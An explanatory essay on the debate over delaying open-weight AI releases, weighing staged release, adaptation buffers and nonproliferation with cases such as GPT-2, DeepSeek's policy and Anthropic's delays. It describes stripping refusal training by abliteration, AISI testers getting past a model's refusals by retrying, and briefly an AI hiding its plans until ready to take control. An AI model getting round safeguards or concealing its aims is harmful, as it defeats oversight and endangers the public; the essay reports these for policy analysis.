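# Delaying the open release of capable AI models to give society time to adapt

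## What open release means and why time matters

Delaying the open release of an AI model means withholding its weights, the numbers that make the model work, for some time after its developer could have published them. Nobody can take back weights once they are published, so supporters of delay want to use the time before release to prepare the rest of society. Delay is one position in a wider debate about how dangerous AI abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, should reach the public. Some people would never publish the most dangerous models, while others would publish them immediately.

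### Weights and who holds them

Training an AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a long process of adjusting numbers called weights. A computer feeds the model text, compares the model's guesses with the actual text, and shifts each weight slightly to make the next guess more accurate. The result is a very large file of weights, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes as billions of numerical parameters that represent the model's knowledge. To answer a question, a computer turns the question into numbers, runs them through the weights and turns the result back into words. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can do this without the involvement or knowledge of the company that trained the model.

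The developer of a closed model keeps that file and lets people use the model only through an interface, such as a website or an API (a connection through which other programs send requests). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone can download, run and modify it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that a model is like a helper, and that some companies control your dealings with the helper while others let you take it home and do what you like with it. "Open source" means that a model's source code is public, and some models are both open-weight and open source.

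The Chinese developer DeepSeek openly released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use and modification. Firms could then install R1 on their own machines, as Inc. Russia reports, and cloud companies could sell access to it independently of DeepSeek.

### What ends when the weights are out

A closed model runs only on computers that its developer controls, so every request and answer passes through them. Nearly everything the developer can do about misuse depends on this. The developer can log requests and search the logs for suspicious patterns. It can run a classifier, a second program that inspects requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. It can close a user's account. It can fix the model or its filters, and every user gets the fixed version with their next request. As a last resort, it can shut the model down.

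Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used several of these powers in 2026. It disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News, the company banned and reported accounts that had misused its models and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. The existing safeguards had evidently not prevented all misuse, but the closed system allowed Anthropic to notice it and respond.

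A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the chance to stop misuse, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government. Requests no longer leave the user's machine, so the developer cannot monitor them, screen them with the classifier on its servers, or close the user's account. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old file still works for everyone who kept it, and people with bad intentions have the least reason to update. Taking the file off the download page does not remove the copies that people have already made and shared.

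Refusal training is one safeguard that remains when a model's weights are released, because the developer adjusts the weights themselves so that the model declines harmful requests. AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse this easily. One method is called abliteration, and a CBS News search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, returned more than 8,000 models. AISI's own testers did not need to reverse the training in DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from 2026. It occasionally refused one of their hacking tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), and the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

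Users also want open weights partly because they are permanent. A firm that builds a product on a downloaded model knows that the developer cannot change or retire it. AISI lists this among the benefits of open weights, along with the firm never having to send its data to the developer.

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on the gravest risks, under which it assesses its online service and its downloadable weights separately (Liu, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 2026). It will test every model it plans to publish with the service's filters switched off, in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. Approval for the website or API does not carry over to the download, so DeepSeek could offer a future model to everyone as a service without releasing its weights (Exame, *IA chinesa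 pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas*, 2026). DeepSeek has not named any model that it will hold back.

### Two reasons to wait

A developer may hold a model back to test it, repair it, or build safeguards around it. It may also hold a model back to give others time to prepare, for instance while software companies fix security holes and governments write rules. News reports tend to call both a "delay".

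Anthropic's delay in training its next model is a clear example of the first purpose, although it involved a closed model long before release. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would start pretraining, the initial stage of training, in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, he said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

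Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes how the company is using the extra time. It has set up highly restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models, to make the weights harder to steal. A developer has no more control over stolen weights than over published ones. The company is also improving its training material so that its models' behaviour better matches what people intend, which researchers call alignment, and moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects.

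Amodei described other delays in the same essay, and some reports confused them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* explains more clearly that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models and separately delayed the training of its next one. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to the release, but he also quotes the passage that explains the pause. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models and is holding back some launches until they improve. It had also limited its employees' use of one model while it continued testing. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on future ones.

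Outsiders can check little of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It also reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. A false statement there carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something, but outsiders have only its word for the exact dates.

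The six weeks and the pause on releases both end when Anthropic judges its own work good enough. Nobody outside the company has to do anything, and the postponed training run has not yet produced a model to prepare for. A delay with the second purpose succeeds only if people outside the developer act before it ends. AISI describes such a period in computer security, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between knowing that a capability is coming and its being widely available.

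The first purpose is narrower when the developer plans to publish the weights. Waiting for a better classifier helps if the classifier runs between the user and the model, as it does with Claude, but it doesn't protect downloaded copies. The developer of an open-weight model can fix only the weights themselves, and must finish before publishing them. Inc. Russia reports that if DeepSeek cannot show a sufficient margin of safety for one of its strongest models, it may postpone the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities. Once a developer has done what it can to the weights, waiting longer lowers the remaining risk only if someone else is using the time.

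In a staged release, a developer first gives access to a few users or releases smaller versions of the model, then gives everyone access. The first users can report faults to the developer while strengthening their own defences. DeepSeek is considering publishing in stages for models in the middle of its three risk levels, according to Inc. Russia.

### The frontier and a fixed capability

People in this debate often refer to "the frontier". *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, defines it as the most advanced AI systems available at a given time, so the frontier moves whenever somebody builds a better model. A fixed capability, by contrast, is a level of ability that stays the same as models improve, such as being able to build a working exploit (a program that uses a flaw in other software to break in) without human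 help.

Phone cameras show the difference between catching up with the leader and gaining a particular ability. The best phone has a better zoom than the cheap ones, and next year's best phone will have a better zoom still. Suppose a zoom is good enough to read a letter on a desk across the street. At first only the most expensive phone has it. Some years later the cheap phones have it too, although they may trail the best phone by as much as ever. A woman who wants to keep the letters on that desk private cares about when ordinary phones get this zoom and whether she has hung curtains by then, rather than which phone is in the lead.

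The spread of the zoom from the first phone to all the others is diffusion. The curtains are adaptation, a change that reduces the harm from an ability while accepting that the ability will spread. AI models follow the same pattern in at least one field. AISI has tracked their hacking skills since 2023, has consistently found that open-weight models trail closed ones, and has measured the lag several times. A particular ability can reach everyone even if open-weight models never catch up with the frontier, because they only have to reach the level the frontier was at when a closed model first had that ability.

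A proposal to "slow down" can mean slowing frontier development or delaying open release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to improve the capabilities of their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. This would affect what the best model can do next year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added that he still considers stopping or pausing AI development altogether neither feasible nor desirable. Delaying an open release, by contrast, lets the best closed models keep advancing and postpones the date when everyone can download a model with a given ability.

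According to Liu, DeepSeek assigns a model one of three levels in a given area of risk by comparing it with other models. A model at the lowest level is weaker in that area than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek may publish it after the applicable safety assessments. A model at the middle level equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones, and needs further analysis and approval. A model at the top level equals or beats the leading closed models, and DeepSeek will publish it only with a demonstrated margin of safety. Suppose a model can build working exploits unaided. While only the best closed models can do the same, it is at the top level. Once another developer publishes a stronger open-weight model, it drops to the lowest level, although its capabilities haven't changed. A model's level can therefore fall even if the harm an attacker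 could do with it has not, because that harm depends on what the model can do and how well others have defended themselves.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose a closed model has an ability that could do serious harm if misused, and an open-weight model will have the same ability later unless someone intervenes. What should developers and governments do about public access to that ability?

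Supporters of delay think developers should eventually publish the weights of a capable model, but later than they could, so that defenders, firms and governments can adapt before everyone has access to its capabilities. Supporters of avoidance, also called nonproliferation, think policy should stop those capabilities from spreading at all, so nobody should publish the weights of a model that has them. Supporters of release without delay think developers should publish the model as soon as it is ready and society should adapt after it is released.

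Public statements do not always fit one of the three. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, CBS News reported. A company could sign that letter and still accept a delay of some months for the most capable models.

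## The case for delaying release so that society can adapt

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI tried this kind of delay with its language model GPT-2, which it announced on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, more than three years before it launched ChatGPT. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects, although it usually needed a few tries and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI at first published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam.

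OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish the result, but it expected that withholding the full model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give AI researchers more time to discuss such models. In May, as MIT Technology Review reported, it switched to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions. It released the last one in November.

| Month in 2019 | Number of weights | What OpenAI published with the model |
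|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months and a model-sharing agreement that others could copy |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Some AI researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution, and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The fast.ai post *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) sets out the arguments for publishing. It takes OpenAI to be claiming that a larger model might do significant harm before the wider community had a chance to consider it. The post adds that even OpenAI did not claim to be confident of this.

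OpenAI used the nine months to study misuse. It gave four research organisations access to the larger models and monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. In the company's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) hoped that the wait had also given outsiders "time to adapt and react". Researchers could work on countermeasures, and the public could become somewhat more sceptical of what it read.

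In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had not found anyone writing the code to do it. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideologies.

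The main technical defence, detecting machine-written text, was not ready. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. If a detector wrongly flagged 5 of every 100 posts written by people, a website that received a million such posts a day would flag 50,000 of them.

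OpenAI published the full model because it had found little sign of misuse and wanted to show other developers a staged release carried through to the end, not because society had adapted to the model. Nobody can tell from this whether the delay helped, since the full model might have done just as little harm had it been released in February. Solaiman and colleagues also warned that they could not easily observe governments and sophisticated criminals.

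OpenAI's decision delayed public access to a model equivalent to the full GPT-2 by six to nine months, since other developers released larger models between August and November. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, though none had published a model of the full size. The delay lasted that long partly because others cooperated. The company Hugging Face and the developers of a similar model named GROVER also held back their larger versions, and a student in Munich who had planned to publish his copy changed his mind after talking to researchers.

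Solaiman later described staged release more generally in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Developers use the time between stages, which has no standard length, to watch for malicious use and research possible harms. As an example of how a staged release can fail, she cited Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered in 2022 as a service on its own computers. The weights leaked 12 days later.

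### Esvelt's argument about pandemics

OpenAI was vague about what people should do with the extra time. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was much more specific about a different danger, the deliberate release of a virus. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates had the skills to assemble a virus from published instructions. He argued that they could not start a new pandemic because nobody had yet publicly identified a virus likely to cause one. Once someone identified such a virus and shared its genome, thousands of people would have the means, and the virus could spread faster than anyone could distribute a vaccine.

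Esvelt wants governments to delay that moment while they build defences. They would ban the small set of experiments that can identify such viruses, make people who disclose one liable for a catastrophe, and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Meanwhile, they would routinely sequence genetic material in samples from air travellers, which could reveal any agent that was spreading, stockpile protective equipment for essential workers, and test germicidal lights for shared buildings. He would keep the restrictions until countries everywhere had reliable ways to contain a pandemic virus.

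Some delay occurs even without a policy, and restrictions lengthen it. Esvelt cites research on how biotechnology spreads, in which a typical advance from a leading laboratory took about one year to reach other laboratories, five years to reach undergraduates and 12 to 13 years to reach high school students.

Esvelt does not recommend delay for every danger. He invented a form of gene drive, a technique that spreads an altered gene through a wild species. He told nobody until he was confident that a second gene drive could overwrite a harmful one, and then he published. Where a countermeasure looks feasible but does not exist yet, he thinks researchers should keep the threat private while they develop one. Where nobody could build a countermeasure with current or near-future technology, he thinks they should never disclose the threat. Delaying release to allow adaptation therefore suits only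 dangers for which people could develop a defense but have not yet done so.

The comparison with AI has a weakness. Esvelt says his restrictions would barely slow useful science, because the experiments he wants to ban do not help anyone develop vaccines. An open-weight model that can find flaws in software helps the people who repair software as well as attackers, so withholding it deprives both.

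### Adapting to a capability that people already have

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of policy. Capability-modifying interventions change what AI systems can do or who can use them, for example by training a model to refuse harmful requests or by offering it only through an interface. Adaptation reduces the harm from AI systems, taking their capabilities and who can use them as given. They compare this with climate policy, in which governments can cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

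The main example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person. The criminal sends them to the staff of an arms manufacturer, breaks into its computers, and sells what he finds to a foreign government, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses. Society can intervene at three points after the criminal has the AI model.

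- It can avoid the harmful use. The manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the state can create a credible threat of punishment.
- It can defend against the attack. The manufacturer can train its staff to recognise fraudulent emails, and can let only a few people open sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval.
- It can remedy the damage after a break-in. The manufacturer can keep misleading documents on its servers, so that the foreign government does not know which ones to believe.

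Bernardi and colleagues use "avoid" in a narrower sense than is usual in the wider debate over open release. They mean preventing harmful use by someone who already has the capability. Nonproliferation, which aims to stop the capability from spreading, would count in their terms as a capability-modifying intervention.

Delaying a release is also capability-modifying, since it changes who can use a model and when. Bernardi and colleagues still recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt, but they doubt that restrictions will be enough on their own. More developers can afford to train a capable model each year, and some will release it without safeguards. Restrictions also block good uses. For example, a model that cannot discuss virology is less helpful to medical students. Adaptation can make openness safer, and without it governments would have to rely mainly on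 restricting open models.

They describe adaptation as a cycle. People identify a risk and estimate how serious it is, find and compare possible responses, carry out the best ones, and measure whether they worked. The results feed into the next assessment. The manufacturer might learn that criminals have started using AI to write emails, train its staff, and send them test messages to see how many still click.

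Adaptation can fail at any step. People may not hear about the risk, the responsible institution may lack money or staff, or a response may need several countries to cooperate. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were well known. They also say they make no claims about the merits of the measures in their examples. Their framework helps people think of defences, but it is not evidence that anyone could finish them during a delay.

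### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

The case for adaptation relies heavily on the claim that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever developers decide. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain that this happens because it gets cheaper over time to train a model to a given level of performance. Training a program to classify the images in a standard test with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

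They trace the fall to better chips, which perform more operations per dollar, and better training methods, which need fewer operations to reach the same performance. A developer who spends *i* dollars gets *b* = *h*(*i*) operations, which produce a model with performance *p* = *a*(*b*). Performance is therefore *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)), and improvements in either *h* or *a* produce a better model for the same money.

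Two separate trends roughly account for the fall in price. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better methods halved the computing needed for 93 percent accuracy about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Over four years, the chips would cut the cost by a factor of 4 and the methods by a factor of about 40. Together they would cut it by a factor of about 160, from $1,000 to about $6. These figures come from image classification, and the evidence for language models is thinner. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

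Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of this trend. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given amount of money buys more performance over time, so the richest developers also move ahead. For example, a large AI company may be the first to train a model that can break into a bank's computers. A few years later, a medium-sized firm can train one without a larger budget, and eventually a hobbyist can too, even if the large company has moved far ahead by then.

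Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people a "critical period", which society can use to prepare. Publishing the weights ends this period at once, because people can then use the model without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues therefore want developers to share weights only with responsible researchers during the critical period. Keeping weights private can only delay the spread, however, because training a model with the same capability gets cheaper over time, so more people can afford to do it.

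During the critical period, the leading developers can use their better models for defence, for instance by finding security holes before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues expect this to work less well in some fields. For example, a very good AI model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse one. The leaders' advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Once a model recognises handwritten digits almost perfectly, a richer company cannot do much better, and everyone else catches up.

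### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposed a policy based on this pattern in 2025. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed a regime to keep dangerous models away from malicious users indefinitely. She agrees with much of their description of the danger. She sets out her argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

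1. AI is getting better at programming and scientific research, and at some point it could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon.
2. Some people will attempt such attacks. Society cannot reliably stop them at present, and a single success could be catastrophic.
3. The danger comes from a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice break into a power grid, and not from whichever model happens to be the best.
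4. Once one developer has reached a fixed capability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly.
5. To keep the capability from spreading, governments would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers, so the controls would become more invasive and less effective.
6. There is a limited period in which people know that malicious users will soon have the capability but do not have it yet, and society can use that period to strengthen its defences.
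7. Policy should therefore lengthen that period and make the most of it, instead of trying to stop the spread indefinitely.

Toner illustrates the problem of control by imagining that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real bombs have not become easier to make in this way, but she writes that an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

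Toner thinks governments and companies can lengthen the adaptation buffer by delaying its end or starting it sooner. They can delay the end by slowing the spread of capabilities, and she values the existing custom of keeping the most advanced models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed her for The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* (2025), described the buffer as starting when someone first demonstrates a capability, but a good forecast can start it sooner.

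Suppose a closed model first builds a working exploit in June, and an open-weight model can do the same the following March. Defenders who start preparing in June have nine months. If tests on earlier models had warned them in January, they would have 14 months, and delaying the open model by three months would give them 17. The forecast doesn't make users of open models wait, but it may be wrong, and people may be slower to spend money on a threat that nobody has demonstrated.

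Toner gives a real example of early warning. By 2025, AI companies were running trials to measure how much their models helped people make biological weapons, and OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already started and that work on defences should start too.

Toner's proposed defences go well beyond using good AI against bad AI. They include teaching the operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they should expect, planning for recovery after a major cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner says that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and that these are sketches rather than recommendations. Esvelt's plan also includes screening and protective equipment, which is some reason to take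 them seriously.

She acknowledges limits to her argument. If AI advances very quickly, society may face several new kinds of misuse within a few years, along with economic disruption and conflict between major powers, and she does not "particularly like our chances" in that case. Even a single threat could be too much if the defences turn out to be very hard to build. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer at all.

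Toner also excludes the danger that AI systems escape human control. She argues that people have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in the wrong hands, but none of dealing with machines more capable than they are. She also does not object to controls aimed at the frontier. Restrictions on chip exports may limit how many organisations can build the very large clusters needed for the most advanced models, though they cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

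Supporters of delay and supporters of nonproliferation sometimes disagree less than they seem to. Toner has found that many people who call for nonproliferation, when she presses them, mostly want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders a head start, which is nearly what she wants. She does not include Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who say explicitly that they want to prevent proliferation indefinitely.

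### What the argument needs

Delaying release helps society adapt only if it postpones public access to the model's capabilities. If another company publishes an equally capable model a week later, or a thief leaks the weights, the developer has given up the benefits of release and defenders have gained almost nothing. The falling cost of training an equivalent model also limits how much time a developer can gain.

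Defenders need warnings specific enough to act on. A hospital can prepare for attackers who exploit old versions of a particular program, but a general warning that AI is becoming dangerous does little to help it prepare. Pilz and colleagues point out that developers may miss some dangerous capabilities until after a model is widely available. Developers can also prepare for misuse that they never find, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

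Delay also helps only if people can complete a defence in the time available. Software companies can repair a flaw once they know about it. For the worst biological agents in Esvelt's scheme, no countermeasure is foreseeable, so a few extra months before release would achieve little, and he advises keeping them secret.

Even where a defence is possible, a delay helps only if people don't postpone their work on it by just as long. Suppose attackers would get a capability in March and a power company would finish its repairs in June, leaving three months of exposure. Delaying the model until June removes that exposure if the company keeps to its schedule. If the company responds to the delay by postponing its repairs until September, it is still exposed for three months, and everyone else has waited longer for the model.

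When the delay ends, the remaining danger must be low enough to justify publishing weights that nobody can take back. If it isn't, the same reasoning supports another delay. A developer that keeps reaching this conclusion will never publish the model, and its policy will be hard to tell apart from the lasting restriction that Toner rejects.

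## The case for keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation

Supporters of lasting restriction accept that developers might never openly release some models. They think a few capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, would be too dangerous to give to everyone even after society had prepared as well as it is likely to.

### The plan of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the best-known version of this view in 2025, in a paper on strategy for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect rival states to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, but they propose nonproliferation to keep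 dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other malicious groups. As an example of the difference, Hendrycks said on a Lawfare podcast that biological capabilities would be very risky in the hands of rogue actors but would interest a superpower less.

A malicious group could train or run a dangerous model of its own, steal someone else's, or get a developer's model to help it. Toner lists the three measures in the plan, which roughly match these routes:

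- Compute security means tracking advanced chips, so that a group cannot quietly collect enough of them to train or run a dangerous model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggest controls in the chips' firmware, the built-in software that operates them.
- Information security means guarding the weights of models that people could misuse, so that nobody can steal or leak them.
- AI safeguards are technical measures, such as refusal training and classifiers, that make a model less likely to help with an attack.

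If a developer publishes the weights, the group no longer needs to steal them and can remove the safeguards. That leaves only the controls on chips, which do little against someone who wants instructions for a weapon and some help with laboratory errors, because answering those questions takes very little computing. The plan therefore cannot work if anyone openly releases a model with the capability.

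### Why preparation may not be enough

Defenders against a pandemic weapon have to succeed every time. If they stop 99 of every 100 attempts and malicious groups make 10 attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent. With 100 attempts, it is about 63 percent. If an open-weight model then doubles attempts to 200, defenders have to halve their failure rate to keep the risk at 63 percent. People can tolerate this level of risk for stolen passwords, but a single pandemic could kill millions.

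In the online post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, the author guesses that publishing models able to help amateurs significantly would cause around 100,000 additional deaths a year on average. A 1 percent chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people would produce the same average, so most years could pass without any deaths. The author worries even more about AI systems taking control from people. Open-weight models could lower that risk by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of AI. This benefit could outweigh the deaths.

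Attackers can also act faster than defenders. A hospital has to find money for new software, test it and train its staff, while an attacker can download a model and start the same evening. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026), two Princeton computer scientists who oppose nonproliferation, accept this point in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. The imbalance is probably worse in biology, because a group has to make a virus only once, while defenders may have to protect billions of people with a vaccine that usually takes years to develop.

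If a developer holds back a harmless model for a month, people lose a month's use of it, but a developer that publishes a dangerous model cannot take it back. Even Microsoft and NVIDIA, which signed the July letter, wrote in a joint paper that a provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable" after publication, as Help Net Security reported in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

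### Can an open frontier model be safe?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a blunter argument in July under the heading "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This" (*AI #179 Part 2*, 2026). He argues that because users can strip out an open model's restrictions, the danger depends on what the model can do without them, and that once models are capable enough, no safeguard makes publishing one safe. He admits that people can disagree about where this level lies, and that it has turned out to be higher than he expected. He also accepts that someone might think the risk is worth taking.

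The evidence supports him about present models. Stephen Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that carefully selecting a model's training data makes it about ten times more resistant to tampering. But current techniques withstood at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining, each of which adjusts the weights slightly, and an attacker can continue past that point. Still, a tenfold gain is large, and nobody has shown that researchers cannot make further ones, so the claim that "nothing can fix this" may hold only for today's methods.

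Microsoft and NVIDIA advise firms to put their own controls around the models they download. That can protect a careful firm and its customers, but it doesn't stop criminals from running their own copies without controls.

Mowshowitz thinks open release could leave people less free, although many people defend open weights because they do not want companies or governments to control AI. If dangerous models spread and people react too late, he expects governments to control the public, with widespread surveillance at best and dictatorship at worst. He thinks holding the model back would have kept everyone "a lot more free".

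His near-term forecast is closer to Toner's. He expects open models to match Claude Mythos, a closed Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, probably within a year. He expects defenders to fix some security flaws before then, but not enough to prevent all attacks, and the same problem to recur with the next generation of models. He doubts that this kind of adaptation will keep working as models improve, because people prepare only for the few dangers they can think of.

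The blogger Scott Alexander also expects open weights to prove unsustainable, but he would not campaign for a ban yet. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly after the first small one, which he calls a "foreshock". He would therefore push for early action only against dangers where waiting for a foreshock would be too late. He includes AI takeover, because a clever AI would hide its plans until it was ready, but not hacking. He thinks bioterrorism doesn't qualify either, because AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. At least half of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism killed nobody, so the first attack with AI help would probably be small.

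Alexander concedes that bioterrorism is rare and AI is improving quickly, so there might be no small attack before a large one. Even if a small attack came first and led to a ban, developers could not recall the models they had already published, so the ban would help only if the models it stopped were much more dangerous.

### How far control would have to go

Toner objects that lasting restriction would grow more invasive over time. Kapoor and Narayanan say it would require governments to restrict open-weight models and even public access to capable closed ones, and to set up a licensing system with lasting authority over which models developers may release. They ask supporters to say where they would stop, such as whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict the movement of AI researchers between countries. They expect the demands to grow as models improve unless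 supporters set clear limits.

Kapoor and Narayanan compare this with the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which it feared would let criminals hide their communications. The government limited exports and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and later government decisions removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. They acknowledge that the public has accepted new government powers in other cases, such as the growth of FBI surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite.

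Controls can cut off more users than intended, even when the models are closed. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

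Governments may also restrict models for reasons that have little to do with terrorists. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that, to protect investment in American models, the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models.

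Supporters of restrictions can answer part of this objection by applying them only to dangerous models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and wants developers to release them only in ways that reduce the risks. This would leave most open models alone, but it would not stop the number of people able to train a dangerous model from growing.

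Mowshowitz's argument about freedom has the same problem. Restricting five developers is much less invasive than watching everyone who might misuse a published model, but the comparison holds only while about five developers can build such a model.

### The nuclear comparison

Countries have limited the spread of nuclear weapons through a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the costs enormous, but note that the system could work at least partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) compares the system to an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. AI has no such ingredient, because people can copy software and technical knowledge indefinitely.

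Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium. NVIDIA dominates their design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly moved NVIDIA chips into China on a large scale, and Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips that developers need. The AI Frontiers article concludes that export controls delay a country's competitors, and that the country must decide how to use that time. Supporters of delay reach much the same conclusion about open release.

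AI also has far more ordinary uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, so restricting AI means giving up more benefits. According to an AI Frontiers article, even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This difference matters more for competition between states than for terrorism. A terrorist may need only a model good enough to guide a novice through making a virus, even if much better models exist.

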